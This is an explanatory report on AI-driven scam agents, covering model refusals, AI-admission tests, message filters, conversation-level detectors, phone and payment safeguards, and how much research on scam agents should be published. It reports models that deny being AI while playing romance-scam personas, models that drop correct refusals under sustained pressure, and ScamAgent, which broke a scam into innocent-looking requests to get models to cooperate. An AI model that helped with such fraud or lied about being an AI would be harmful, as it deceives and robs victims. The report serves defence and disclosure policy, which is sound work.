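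Both figures probably understate the protection, because the tests left out the live monitoring that Anthropic adds in normal operation and the grading was deliberately strict. But both are averages across subjects as different as illegal drugs and targeted violence, so they don't show how often the model would help with fraud.

Long conversations are still harder to handle safely than single requests. In the child safety tests, for example, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.9% of single requests through the API, but only 84% of longer conversations were appropriate from start to finish. The two tests use different scoring rules, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

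Anthropic's tests of influence operations resemble a scam more closely, because the simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive purpose. Fable 5.1 helped with the legitimate parts of a social media campaign but declined to disguise the accounts as independent people. Across all subjects, reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Earlier models had similar weaknesses. In May, Anthropic described a few conversations in which Claude Opus 4.8 withdrew a correct refusal under sustained pressure. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 failed mostly on requests that looked harmless.

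The two fraud simulations from late 2026 are more direct evidence. In *Cheap Date?*, the leading closed models generally stopped before asking for money, but the marketplace scam in *I Do Intend to Deliver* succeeded in most conversations. Refusals by current models therefore seem to stop only some scams. They also protect people only while the developer runs the model. A developer can retrain a hosted model, change its instructions or close a suspicious account, but it can't do any of this once someone is running a downloaded copy.

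### Admitting to being an AI

A model could also protect people by admitting that it is an AI when they ask. Gressel and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, each playing their romance-baiting persona. They asked each model five questions that an ordinary user might ask, 20 times each. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 trials, so the true rate for each model in that set-up could be at most about 3%.

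Newer models are not necessarily more candid. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, as less honest under pressure than its other recent models. That finding covers false statements in general, so it doesn't show how the model would answer this question.

If a scam agent admitted to being an AI when asked, a romance-baiting scam would probably end, because the victim's trust depends on believing they are talking to a person. The admission would help less against phone scams, since many people gave sensitive information to the voice-phishing system ViKing even though they suspected it was an AI. Requiring models to always answer this question truthfully would rarely interfere with ordinary use, since people playing an interactive story already know that the characters are programs.

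Gressel and colleagues also suggest that users test a new acquaintance with tasks that people do better than language models, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. These tests will become less useful as models improve. They also can't expose human scammers, including scam-compound workers who paste in replies from ChatGPT but could solve the puzzles themselves.

### Why message filters miss a friendly scam

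A message filter is a separate program that checks what a model or user writes and flags harmful messages. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that large companies offer to developers. They used a language model to generate 250 conversations of each of four kinds, and three experts on romance-baiting reviewed a sample. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which a filter flagged at least one message.

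| Filter | Tax scam | E-commerce scam | Romance-baiting | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 97.6 | 75.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Moderation API (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 18.8 | 0.4 |
| Perspective (Google) | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |

Llama Guard did well on the tax scams, which are short and threatening. It also caught most of the e-commerce scams, in which a buyer pretends to have overpaid and demands the difference back. The other two filters missed both types, which is unsurprising because they mainly look for abusive language.

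None of the filters detected romance-baiting. The researchers read the flagged messages and found that every flag was a false alarm. For example, OpenAI's filter misclassified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Each romance dialogue ran for seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day, or 210 to 350 turns in total. A filter that wrongly flags only one message in every 1,000 to 1,700 would flag about 19% of conversations that long, which is enough to explain the 18.8%.

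A kind message gives a filter nothing to detect, because a message is evidence of fraud only if scammers send it more often than other people do. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds of a scam after the message = odds before × (how often scams contain it ÷ how often ordinary chats contain it)

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a scam and the rest are chats between friends. If nine in ten of each include a question such as "Have you eaten?", seeing that question leaves the probability of a scam at one in 1,000. Now suppose that half of all scams, but only one chat in 100,000, combine a threat of arrest with a demand for gift cards. That combination is 50,000 times as common in scams, so seeing it raises the odds to about 50 to 1 in favour of a scam. A more sensitive filter wouldn't solve the problem with kind messages, because it would flag friends at the same rate as scammers.

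### Judging the whole conversation

As in ScamAgent's Medicare call, the order of events reveals more than any single message. Gressel and colleagues propose software that looks for patterns across a conversation, such as intimacy that grows unusually fast and then a turn to money. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, in *AI-in-the-Loop*, describe one way to do this. Their system gives each message from the other person a scam score, *s*, and combines the scores as the conversation continues. One method adds them up. Another keeps a moving average, *e*, that gives recent messages more weight:

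*e*ₜ = φ*s*ₜ + (1 − φ)*e*ₜ₋₁, where φ = 2/(*T* + 1) and *T* is the number of messages

The system adds a score for the whole conversation, including the user's replies, and warns the user when the total passes a threshold. The conversation score matters most in romance-baiting. If every message is kind and scores close to zero, the moving average stays close to zero too. With the simple sum, small scores accumulate, so any long friendship will eventually pass the threshold.

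Published results for detectors of this kind look good. In *AI-in-the-Loop*, the best model missed 4.5% of scams on one dataset, and its F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy) of 0.90 suggests that roughly 15% of its alarms were false. *SCRIPTMIND* reports a false-alarm rate of 2% for a Korean model trained on scam scripts, against an average of 24% for commercial models without that training. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a detector that missed 2 of 128 scams and raised false alarms in 4 of 150 harmless conversations (2.7%).

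Even 2.7% is a high false-alarm rate for everyday use, because most conversations are harmless. If one conversation in 1,000 were a scam, that last detector would raise about 27 false alarms for every scam it caught. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues warn of "warning fatigue", in which people who see too many warnings start to ignore them. The four actual false alarms all came from genuine wrong-number exchanges of six to nine turns. Romance-baiting often begins with a fake wrong-number message, so a detector that ignored such exchanges would miss many scams at the start.

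The harmless conversations in that test were also short, with a median length close to those six to nine turns. The result therefore provides little evidence of how often the detector would flag a real friendship that has lasted for hundreds of messages.

A detector also needs access to the right part of the conversation. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) reports on real scam conversations collected with Chatterbox, a program that poses as a potential victim on social media. In 63% of conversations, the scammer asked to move to another app. The paper gives two different figures for when this request typically came, 11 messages in and 24 messages in. Cash App accounts and cryptocurrency addresses appeared in only a few conversations, typically after 70 messages or more.

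The social network therefore sees a short, friendly exchange, and the request for money comes later on an app such as WhatsApp, whose operator can't read the encrypted messages. A detector that runs on the victim's own phone could follow both parts of the conversation. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) presents a chatbot for the messaging app LINE that identifies the stage a romance scam has reached and gives advice. Such tools have to process private conversations. Hossain and colleagues train their detector on users' devices so the raw messages stay there, and *One Size Fits All?* (2025) proposes an adjustable tool for removing personal details from phone transcripts.

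### Voices, phone lines and warnings

A voice-cloning company can ask the speaker to read a new sentence before it copies the voice. This check would stop someone from cloning a grandchild's voice from an online video. It wouldn't stop a scammer posing as a bank clerk, because the victim doesn't know the clerk's voice, so any synthetic voice would work.

Badhe recommends a broader check, with the speech provider examining the text again before turning it into speech. The provider receives every line the agent speaks, so it could judge the call as a whole. The criminal module CallFlow used commercial speech services, whose providers could notice the calls and cut them off. Providers couldn't do this if criminals ran a speech model on their own computers.

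Software can also try to recognise a synthetic voice or a lie. In a 2025 survey, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote that detection of synthetic speech was falling behind the quality of the voices. Even a perfect detector would reveal only that the caller was an AI, as many honest callers are. Lie detection looks for signs of deception in the speaker's voice, and a synthetic voice may have none because the program that produces it feels no strain. The victim's voice may be more useful, since the survey suggests that growing engagement in it could show that the deception is working. This should apply equally to human and AI callers.

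Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues describe caller identification as the most common defence against voice phishing. American phone companies now attach a digital signature to many calls to show whether the caller has the right to use the displayed number. The signature makes it harder to fake a bank's number, but it doesn't show what the caller intends, and a criminal can rent a number legally. It also doesn't protect victims of the ATHR platform, because they make the call themselves.

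In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the country's law on automated calls, so callers generally need consent before using one. Scammers already break more serious laws, so they have little reason to obey this one. The rule may still help if honest companies follow it, because an unexpected call from an AI voice would then be suspicious in itself.

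Phones can also warn their owners during a call, though a warning helps only if the owner acts on it. Google introduced such a warning on some Pixel phones in November 2024, using software that analyses the conversation on the phone itself. Hossain and colleagues cite two earlier detectors for live calls, with accuracies of 92% and 98%.

The *SCRIPTMIND* study compared people who received no warning, people who were warned when the caller asked for financial information, and people who received predictions at each stage of what the scammer would say next. The third group was significantly more suspicious late in the call. However, the researchers had told all the participants that a scam was possible. The result also concerns suspicion rather than compliance, and people in other experiments have complied while suspicious. *When Suspicion Becomes Detection* (2026), a study of online dating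 scams, cites research showing that victims often explain away early warning signs, so they may also explain away a warning from their phone.

### AI systems that keep scammers talking

Scam-baiting means pretending to be a victim to waste a scammer's time or collect evidence. An early automated system called Lenny played recorded clips to phone scammers, and another, Re:Scam, from the organisation Netsafe, answered scam emails with fixed templates. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a newer system in which ChatGPT suggests replies to scam emails and a person can approve them before they go out. One measure of these systems' success is how often scammers reveal useful information, such as bank details.

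Chatterbox is designed for slower scams. During seven weeks in the summer of 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted its invented victims, and it held conversations with 568 of them. The longest lasted 46 days and 487 messages. The language model cost only about $2 a day at peak use, but people also had to review the conversations. Spokoyny and colleagues required human approval for the first ten exchanges with each new contact, partly to avoid deceiving an honest stranger.

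About 17% of the conversations produced evidence such as a payment account, an email address or a link. The share was 37% among conversations that moved to WhatsApp. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges could use this evidence to find and block the accounts that receive stolen money.

Wasting scammers' time is less valuable than collecting evidence from them. A scam compound worker who handles 100 chats at once loses little to one fake victim, and an agent's operator pays only for the extra text. The evidence is equally useful whether a person or an agent wrote the scam messages. However, scammers do check for fake victims. They asked for a selfie in a fifth of the conversations, and some asked directly whether the other person was real.

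### Payment delays and call-backs

A payment delay gives the victim time to discover the fraud before the money leaves the bank. Since October 2024, British law has allowed banks to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours beyond the normal deadline. The delay is most useful against scams that depend on haste. A caller who poses as an injured grandchild is unlikely to keep up the story for three days while relatives talk to each other.

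Romance-baiting is harder to stop this way. The scammer has often spent months gaining the victim's trust and can use the delay to reassure them, so the bank also has to persuade its own customer. One chance to intervene comes when the customer writes to a company's support staff. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) describes software that reads customer-service chats and usually identifies the type of scam within one or two turns of the first evidence. The software becomes more accurate as the customer reveals more, so the company has to choose between an early warning and a reliable one.

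A call-back means hanging up and ringing the supposed caller on a number from another source, such as the back of a bank card. Even a good cloned voice can't defeat this check, because the call reaches the real person or bank. A number given in the suspicious message isn't safe to use. ATHR's emails, for example, include one that leads to the scammers. Organisations can require staff to make call-backs. Even simple stalling often made ViKing give up.

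None of the experiments with agents included a bank delay or a proper call-back, so the argument for both safeguards is based on how the scams work.

### What defenders need to know

The table shows how much each safeguard depends on knowledge of scam agents. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | Who can change it | How quickly | What they need to know about scam agents |
|---|---|---|---|
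| Refusals | Model developers | Days for instructions, months for training | How a scam appears to the model across many requests |
| Admission of being an AI | Model developers | Months | Very little |
| Conversation-level detection | Messaging apps and phone makers | Weeks to months | How scam conversations develop |
| Checks on voices and scripts | Voice providers | Days to weeks | Little for consent checks, more for reviewing scripts |
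| Caller identification | Phone companies and regulators | Years | Nothing |
| Scam-baiting | Researchers, police and companies | Days | How scammers test their victims |
| Payment delays | Banks, sometimes after a change in the law | Months to years | Nothing |
| Call-backs | Anyone | Immediately | Nothing |

Refusals and conversation-level detection depend most on knowing what scams look like. The Korean model in *SCRIPTMIND* raised far fewer false alarms after training on scam scripts, so examples help. Many examples can come from human scams, because agents such as the one Gressel and colleagues built follow the same playbooks. Developers need evidence about agents mainly to learn how a scam appears in the requests a model receives, each of which may seem innocent.

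A bank can delay a payment simply because it is unusual for the customer, whether the scammer is a trafficked worker, a criminal with a cloned voice or an AI agent. Calling back requires even less information, because the person doesn't have to judge the caller's voice or story.

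## What have researchers published and withheld?

Researchers who have built a scam agent can publish as little as one sentence stating that it works, or as much as a program that anyone can run. No team behind the six demonstrations compared below is known to have publicly released its agent's code, but one paper includes its agent's instructions and another includes a complete scam call. Only one team is known to have warned several AI companies about its findings.

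### Seven levels of release

The level of release is how much of a demonstration the researchers make public. At the lowest level, they report only the finding, for instance that an agent can persuade people to reveal their passwords by phone. They can add measurements (success rates and costs), the design (the agent's parts and what each one does), and sample conversations. They can also release the prompts, which are the written instructions for the language model, including its persona and aim, and then the code that connects the model to the other parts. At the highest level, they provide a working service that lets people use the agent without building it.

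| Level | What a defender gains | What a researcher repeating the work gains | What a fraudster gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | A reason to prepare | A claim to test | Knowledge that the method works |
| Measurements | The size of the problem | Figures to compare with new results | A guide to what works and what it costs |
| Design | Places to intervene | Enough to build a similar agent | A plan that still needs building and tuning |
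| Sample conversations | Examples for detectors and staff training | A check on what counted as success | Wording to copy |
| Prompts | A realistic test for a model's refusals | Nearly the same agent | Much of the tuning already done |
| Code | A system to test defences against | The closest possible repeat | A program to adapt and run |
| Working service | A live system to study | A repeat with little effort | Fraud without technical skill |

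Turning a system's design into good prompts takes trial and error. Before the main ViKing experiment, Figueiredo and colleagues ran three pilot studies and used the first mainly to tune the language model and its instructions. Someone who has the finished prompts can skip much of that work.

Defenders need different levels of detail. A bank deciding whether to delay payments can work from measurements. Someone training a detector needs hundreds of conversations, so one printed sample is of little use to them, although it may be enough for a fraudster to imitate. Model developers learn most from prompts, because those are what a scam agent sends to their models.

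Researchers can send prompts to a developer privately, so defenders may receive more than the public does. Telling those who can fix a weakness before telling the public is called coordinated disclosure.

### What the six demonstrations released

In the table, "none known" means that there is no known public statement. Researchers may have contacted a company without mentioning it.

| Demonstration | Most detailed material in public | Agent's code and prompts | AI companies told first | Reason for withholding |
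|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Design and one call | Agents kept private | None known | Possible misuse |
| ViKing | Prompt template and sample calls | Prompt template printed, code shared case by case | None known | Possible misuse |
| ScamAgent | Design and one full call | One example prompt printed, no code release known | None known | None given |
| Gressel and colleagues | Design, chat excerpts and synthetic dialogues | Withheld, apart from excerpts and summaries | Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Possible misuse and privacy |
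| Heiding and colleagues, email | Measurements and an outline of the design | No release known | None known | None known |
| Heiding and colleagues, voice | Measurements, types of story and names of voice models | No release known | Meta, whose staff took part | None known |

The email experiment produced measurements that defenders can use. In the journal version, Heiding and colleagues also tested five language models as detectors of phishing. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught 97.25% of the phishing emails in the larger of two datasets and raised no false alarms. The models did significantly better when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked about its intention. An email provider can apply that result without knowing how anyone wrote the attack emails.

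The earlier preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, also cites an October 2024 White House memorandum that called for better tests of whether AI models can conduct phishing and other cyberattacks. That is a good reason to do the research but a weaker one to publish the details, since a government can receive test results in private.

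Measurements can help criminals too. The voice study, which did not build a new agent, ranks stories by how many people might comply and voice models by how much a criminal could earn with them. A fraudster can use both rankings immediately, but the companies behind the profitable voices can also use them to judge how urgently they need to look for abuse.

### The romance-baiting study

Gressel and colleagues give the fullest account of their choices. They will not distribute the agent's source code and prompts, the interview transcripts, the scam playbook, or the code they used to test whether models admit to being AI. They say that the code and prompts would materially help people deceive others, and that they had a duty to protect participants' privacy.

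The risk of misuse is a reason to withhold the agent and the playbook. Privacy matters most for the interviews, because many of the interviewees had escaped from forced labour, and a syndicate might recognise one of them from a few details.

The team released the synthetic dialogues from its test of message filters, along with the code that generated them and the code that ran the filters on them. It used synthetic dialogues because ethics rules did not allow it to send real victims' chats to the companies that run the filters. They were also easier to publish because they contain nobody's private messages. However, other researchers can't use them to find out how the filters treat real romance-baiting chats.

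Some results are therefore easier to check than others. Anyone can rerun the filter test, but repeating the week-long chat experiment would be harder. The paper includes the trust questionnaires and summaries of the personas and the daily agenda, but another team would have to write its own prompts. If its results differed, that team could not tell whether the prompts or the volunteers were responsible.

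The interviews are the hardest part to check. The paper lists the themes the researchers looked for, with sample quotations. Two researchers independently classified some of the interviews and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement) of 0.82 out of a possible 1. This is evidence that they interpreted the notes consistently, but not that the notes were complete. Outsiders also can't confirm that all 34 insiders asked about AI described using ChatGPT daily.

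Gressel and colleagues withheld the scam playbook, but part of its content is public. Their paper includes a table of its main tactics with example messages, and the code that generates the synthetic dialogues also uses tactics from the playbook. This seems a reasonable compromise, because the generator writes both sides of an invented conversation and cannot reply to a real person, scam compounds already have their own playbooks, and people who build detectors need examples.

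The paper also quotes a short instruction that led the models to deny being an AI. Quoting it is harder to defend, because the finding would have been just as clear without the exact words. But the instruction is so simple that leaving it out would have done very little to prevent misuse.

In August 2025 the team reported its findings to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models or filters it had tested. It told them that the syndicates were using commercial models, that the message filters had failed and that the models would deny being an AI.

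The researchers also recommended remedies, such as monitoring for patterns typical of scams. They do not report how the companies replied or whether any changed a product. A company can often fix an ordinary software flaw with an update, but it has no comparable fix for a model that writes kind messages. A model that denies being an AI is a narrower problem, which a developer could address through training.

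Gressel and colleagues justify publication on the grounds that syndicates already use language models and are building AI teams, so companies, governments and the public need to know about the threat. This is a strong argument for publishing the finding, which would teach the syndicates little, but a much weaker one for publishing the agent. No insider knew of a program that ran the whole trust-building stage by itself, so a tested agent would have given the syndicates something new. Publishing the finding while withholding the code was therefore consistent.

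### Is ViKing open-source?

Figueiredo and colleagues write in their preprint that they will not release ViKing's code publicly, to reduce the risk of misuse, but will share it case by case for research only. They repeat this in the published version.

The researchers built ViKing from AI services that anyone can pay to use, but that does not make ViKing itself public. The paper links to a public repository that carries ViKing's name. According to the paper, the repository holds study materials such as the recruitment flyer, the participants' instructions and videos, and the personas for the harmless calls.

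ViKing's code remains private, but its paper reveals more about how to control the agent than the paper on the romance-baiting agent does. It contains the full prompt template, names the commercial service behind each part and includes transcripts of calls. Figueiredo and colleagues also report which language models they compared and why they chose one, which would save a fraudster some testing.

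Some of this detail helps readers interpret the results. For example, the researchers had told ViKing not to press people too hard and to end the call if someone would not cooperate, because earlier versions had been too insistent, which made the calls long and expensive. The 52% of participants who disclosed sensitive information were therefore dealing with a caller that gave up fairly easily. A more persistent one might have done better or might have aroused more suspicion. But the paper explains this in ordinary prose, so readers did not need the exact wording of the prompt.

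The paper also prints one malicious persona in full as an example. It is not one of the five personas ViKing used in the experiment, so it doesn't help anyone repeat the calls. The researchers could have left it out without weakening the science.

Sharing code case by case is a compromise between secrecy and open release that lets other researchers check the work, provided somebody screens the requests. Figueiredo and colleagues do not explain who qualifies or who decides. They also suggest that organisations could use ViKing to train employees, as companies already do with fake phishing emails. But the policy as written allows sharing only for research, so it excludes companies that want the code only for training, one of the main defensive uses the researchers propose.

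The university's ethics board guided and approved the whole project, including the publication of the results. The paper does not record whether the board discussed printing the prompt.

### ScamAgent

Badhe published ScamAgent's design, a general account of how it got models to cooperate, and the full nine-turn Medicare call, with notes giving the agent's subgoal and tactic for each turn. The notes explain the purpose of sentences that look harmless on their own. This makes the call more useful to defenders than a plain transcript, but fraudsters could learn from the notes too.

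Badhe's paper on ScamAgent has a short section on ethical safeguards. The system could not place outside calls or reach live communication platforms. The simulations used no personal or financial information, and Badhe based the simulated victims on publicly documented scams without identifying anyone. These measures made the experiment safe to run, but they don't affect what readers do with the paper.

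In the preprint of the conference paper, Badhe does not mention warning OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, whose models ScamAgent used. Badhe may have contacted the companies without writing about it. The preprint also does not mention releasing the code or deciding to withhold it, so readers can't tell whether the code is missing as a precaution or for some other reason.

There is a stronger case for publishing the agent's design than for publishing the call. Badhe proposes defences that correspond to parts of the agent, such as limits on its memory, restrictions on posing as an official and a second check before text becomes speech. Readers need to know that the agent has a memory, a persona and a voice to assess these proposals. Two or three turns of the call would probably have been enough to show how the agent hides its purpose.

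The paper leaves out some data that would have been safe to publish, such as a list of how each conversation ended. This list would show why the published percentages do not fit the stated number of conversations. It would contain no scam wording and give a fraudster almost no new information. A paper can therefore reveal a lot at the higher levels of release and still have incomplete measurements.

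News coverage brought the outline of ScamAgent's design to people who don't read research papers. Help Net Security's *ScamAgent shows how AI could power the next wave of scam calls* describes the agent's steps from a harmless greeting to the request for sensitive information. Potential victims can learn to recognise that sequence, which human scammers already know.

### When an AI company helps write the study

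The 2026 voice study tested six models, including Meta's Llama Full Duplex. Half of its authors work at Meta, three others are at Harvard, and one is an independent researcher.

A company whose employees help run a study learns the results early, and those employees can explain the methods to the people who build its product. Meta, whose employees took part, therefore needed no separate warning. The developers of the other five models did not have this advantage, and there is no public record that Heiding and colleagues warned them.

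The risk is that Meta has an interest in how its model, Llama, performs. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the team's own summary of the study, lists Llama among the three models that would lose money for a criminal. Listeners found Llama significantly less human-like than Sesame in harmless calls. These results make Llama look safer than its competitors but worse as a product. Meta would presumably prefer a model that sounds natural and is useless to criminals, so only the first result serves its interests.

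The profit estimate deserves more scrutiny than the listeners' ratings, which came from members of the public, because it depends on what the researchers assumed each model costs to run. A lower assumed cost could have made Llama appear profitable, so it matters whether Meta's employees or the outside researchers chose that figure. There is no evidence that Meta influenced it, and other researchers could recalculate the result with their own cost assumptions.

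The policy advice is similarly mixed. The summary recommends research on how to limit abuse "at minimal cost to developers", a condition that suits a company like Meta. It also recommends that regulators define who is responsible when AI systems cause harm, which could be expensive for Meta. The employees' affiliations appear on the paper's first page, so readers can take the company's interest into account.

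### How security companies publish

Security companies face a similar choice when they discover a criminal tool. They publish threat reports to warn customers and the public, and often include technical details that help others block the tool. Group-IB, for instance, named the commercial speech services behind CallFlow, the AI caller in a Mexican fraud kit. Abnormal AI published the name and price of ATHR, a platform that criminals can buy.

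Figueiredo and colleagues also named the services they used, but their list in the ViKing paper mainly shows readers which combination worked in a laboratory. When Group-IB names a speech service, the provider learns that criminals are using its product and can look for their accounts. Someone who wants to build an AI caller could learn much the same from either source.

Security companies can also argue that criminals already have the tool, but only those who built or bought it do. A fraudster who has never heard of ATHR can learn from a threat report that it exists and what it costs, so such reports can work as free advertising even when the company leaves out where to buy the product.

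Unlike Gressel and colleagues, companies that publish threat reports usually don't explain what they withheld and why. Outsiders therefore find it hard to tell whether a company left something out to protect an investigation, kept it for paying customers or never had it. For example, Group-IB's report on CallFlow doesn't include call volumes or success rates. Those figures would help banks and governments judge how much harm AI callers do, and would be less useful to a new fraudster than the names of the services.

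## Who gains more from publication, defenders or fraudsters?

Publishing the finding that a scam agent works probably helps defenders more than fraudsters, while publishing working code probably does the reverse. Publishing a design falls somewhere in between. As of 2026, criminals can learn little from the design of a phone agent, because some of them already sell such agents, but they might still learn something from the design of an agent that can keep up a romance for months. Nobody has measured either side's gain, so the judgement depends on what each side already knows, what it can do with new knowledge and how quickly it can act.

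### Five questions about a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, developed a way to judge this after a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Critics argued from computer security, where researchers normally publish the flaws they find. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the AI community had borrowed too heavily from computer security. They listed the conditions under which published knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. These conditions can be summarized as five questions.

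Publication gives attackers little if they would discover the same knowledge themselves or learn it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the related excuse that another research team will soon publish the same thing, because every team could say that. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

A paper helps only those fraudsters who read it, understand it and have whatever else the crime requires. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose that, of 1,000 people who want to run an automated phone scam, 50 could build the agent without help, 150 could build it from a published design, and 400 could run it with finished code. Publishing the design would then enable 100 more people to run the scam, and publishing the code would enable another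 250.

Publication can lead defenders to start work on a fix by alerting them to a problem they did not know about, or by giving them an idea they would not have had. It does neither if they were already working on the fix.

*Does a fix exist?* Some weaknesses disappear after a small change, while others are part of how a system works.

The answer depends partly on how fast a fix can spread. A company can change its own website for every user at once, but a fix that requires millions of people to change a habit takes far longer and never reaches all of them.

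These questions cover only deliberate misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out the general benefits of open science, which could make a paper worth publishing even if it helps criminals slightly more than defenders.

### Software flaws and human trust

The last two questions have favorable answers for software flaws. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. In a typical case, *XOXO* (2025) describes an attack on AI coding assistants that the researchers reported privately to GitHub, which makes one of them. When they later retested GitHub's assistant, the attack seemed to have stopped working.

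AI has made this kind of repair faster. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, cite Mozilla's count of 423 security fixes for Firefox in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Mozilla had used an Anthropic model to find many of the flaws.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, explain why computer security came to favour openness. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, so keeping it secret leaves it for the next attacker to find. Published attacks also teach other designers what to avoid. They accept that secrecy can make an attack harder but object to relying on it, and they describe a field that prefers disclosure in stages to releasing everything immediately.

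Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that this experience carries over to AI that imitates people. In one of their examples, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The "vulnerability" was that people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that no update can remove. Telling people to trust voices less may lead them to hang up on a real relative in trouble.

Door locks are between software and people in how easily their weaknesses can be fixed. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher, who came from computer security, irresponsible.

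Detection is not a reliable substitute for a patch either. The makers of Grover, a program that wrote fake news articles, also built a detector for its output. After they discarded the articles the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless they retrained it on many of them. A fraudster with a copy of a scam detector could likewise keep rewriting a message until it passed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns more generally that AI developed for defence may also speed up attacks, and treats steering the balance between the two as an unsolved problem.

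Institutions are easier to change than people's habits, so call-backs and payment delays can partly protect against phone scams that depend on haste. Institutions can introduce these measures without knowing how the agent works. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about nuclear weapons, noting that the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

### The finding, the design and the code

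The table applies the five questions to scam agents in 2026. It covers three of the levels of release, because most of the disagreement is about those.

| Question | The finding | The design | Working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would fraudsters get it anyway? | Yes | Mostly for phone scams, less clearly for long romances | Only if they can build, buy or rent an agent |
| Can they use it? | Only after building an agent | With programming skill or a capable coding tool | Yes, once they have phone lines, targets and a way to collect money |
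| Will defenders start work? | Yes, if they did not know | It shows them where to intervene | It lets specialists run closer tests |
| Does a fix exist? | Partly: call-backs and payment delays | Partly: checks by voice providers and detectors that follow a whole conversation | No additional fix, only better tests of existing ones |
| How fast does the fix spread? | At once in one firm, slowly among the public | Within weeks or months where a few companies are in control | More slowly than the code |

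Defenders gain more from the finding because they can act on it directly. A bank that learns that programs can talk customers out of their passwords can tighten its checks the same week, while a fraudster who learns this still has to build or buy the program. In 2024 the finding was new to more people on both sides, but banks had the same advantage then.

Whether publishing an agent's design helps fraudsters more than defenders depends on the scam. Any developer of voice products would think of the parts that a phone agent needs. An agent that chats for weeks needs less obvious parts, such as the daily summaries and the module for restarting quiet conversations that Gressel and colleagues built. None of their interviewees knew of an operation that had automated all of the trust-building, so even an outline of those parts may have been new to the syndicates. Defenses are also weaker against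 this kind of scam, because message filters missed the friendly chats and a victim who has trusted someone for months may not use a payment delay to reconsider. But some interviewees were AI specialists who worked for the syndicates, and such people could probably have designed something similar.

Publishing a scam agent's code helps fraudsters more than defenders, mainly because more fraudsters are likely to use it. At most a few hundred specialists at model companies, banks, phone companies and universities need to run the agent for defence, and researchers can identify them and send them the code privately. There are probably far more fraudsters who could run the agent but not build it, and nobody can withdraw the code once it is public.

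### Are criminals already ahead?

Supporters of publication often argue that criminals already have the technology. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how to manipulate the answers of AI search engines, uses this argument carefully. Companies already sell such manipulation, so the researchers expect their measurements to help defenders more than manipulators. They published the measurements but withheld the templates that generate the manipulative text.

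The argument is weaker as a defence of releasing code. Criminals differ in their skills and tools, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable wrongdoers. Someone working alone may gain a great deal from free code, even if a syndicate with its own programmers gains nothing.

Prices on the criminal market give a rough idea of how much fraudsters would gain from published code. ATHR, the criminal platform with an AI caller, costs $4,000 plus a tenth of the profits. Free code of the same quality would save about that much for a fraudster who can find the seller and trusts the product. It would be worth more to someone who cannot find a seller or suspects that the seller is another fraudster.

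Attackers sometimes use public code. Happe and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which someone used open-source agent software to hack Thailand's Ministry of Finance. The case involves hacking rather than fraud, but it is a counterexample to the suggestion that serious attackers would always prefer their own tools.

Supporters of publication can reply that building a scam agent was never the main obstacle to fraud. Fraudsters also need phone lines, targets and money launderers, which they can't get from a research paper. Badhe writes that ready-made speech synthesis can turn ScamAgent's scripts into calls with minimal technical expertise. That may be true of generating the speech, but ScamAgent placed no real calls, and ViKing, which did, needed several rounds of tuning.

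### Do companies and the public need the details?

A company that knows about a problem may do nothing until the public knows too. Happe and colleagues describe a lasting split in computer security between practitioners who publish flaws to force a response and companies that want to hear about them privately first.

The evidence on scam agents does not settle whether defenders or fraudsters gain more from publication. Gressel and colleagues reported their results privately to four companies, but there is no public account of what those companies changed. GitHub apparently did fix its coding assistant after a private report, but GitHub had a specific flaw to fix. There is no known case of a company improving its protection against scam agents because of a published demonstration.

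Publication is easier to justify when researchers have no particular party to notify privately. A software flaw usually has one owner, but Happe and colleagues argue that coordinated disclosure is practically infeasible for an autonomous hacking agent because it attacks whatever weakness it finds. Similarly, a scam agent can target anyone who answers a phone, and researchers cannot write privately to everyone who could help, such as banks, phone companies, voice providers and the police. This is a strong reason to publish the finding and the places where defenders can intervene, but not to publish the prompts, which matter mainly to a handful of model developers.

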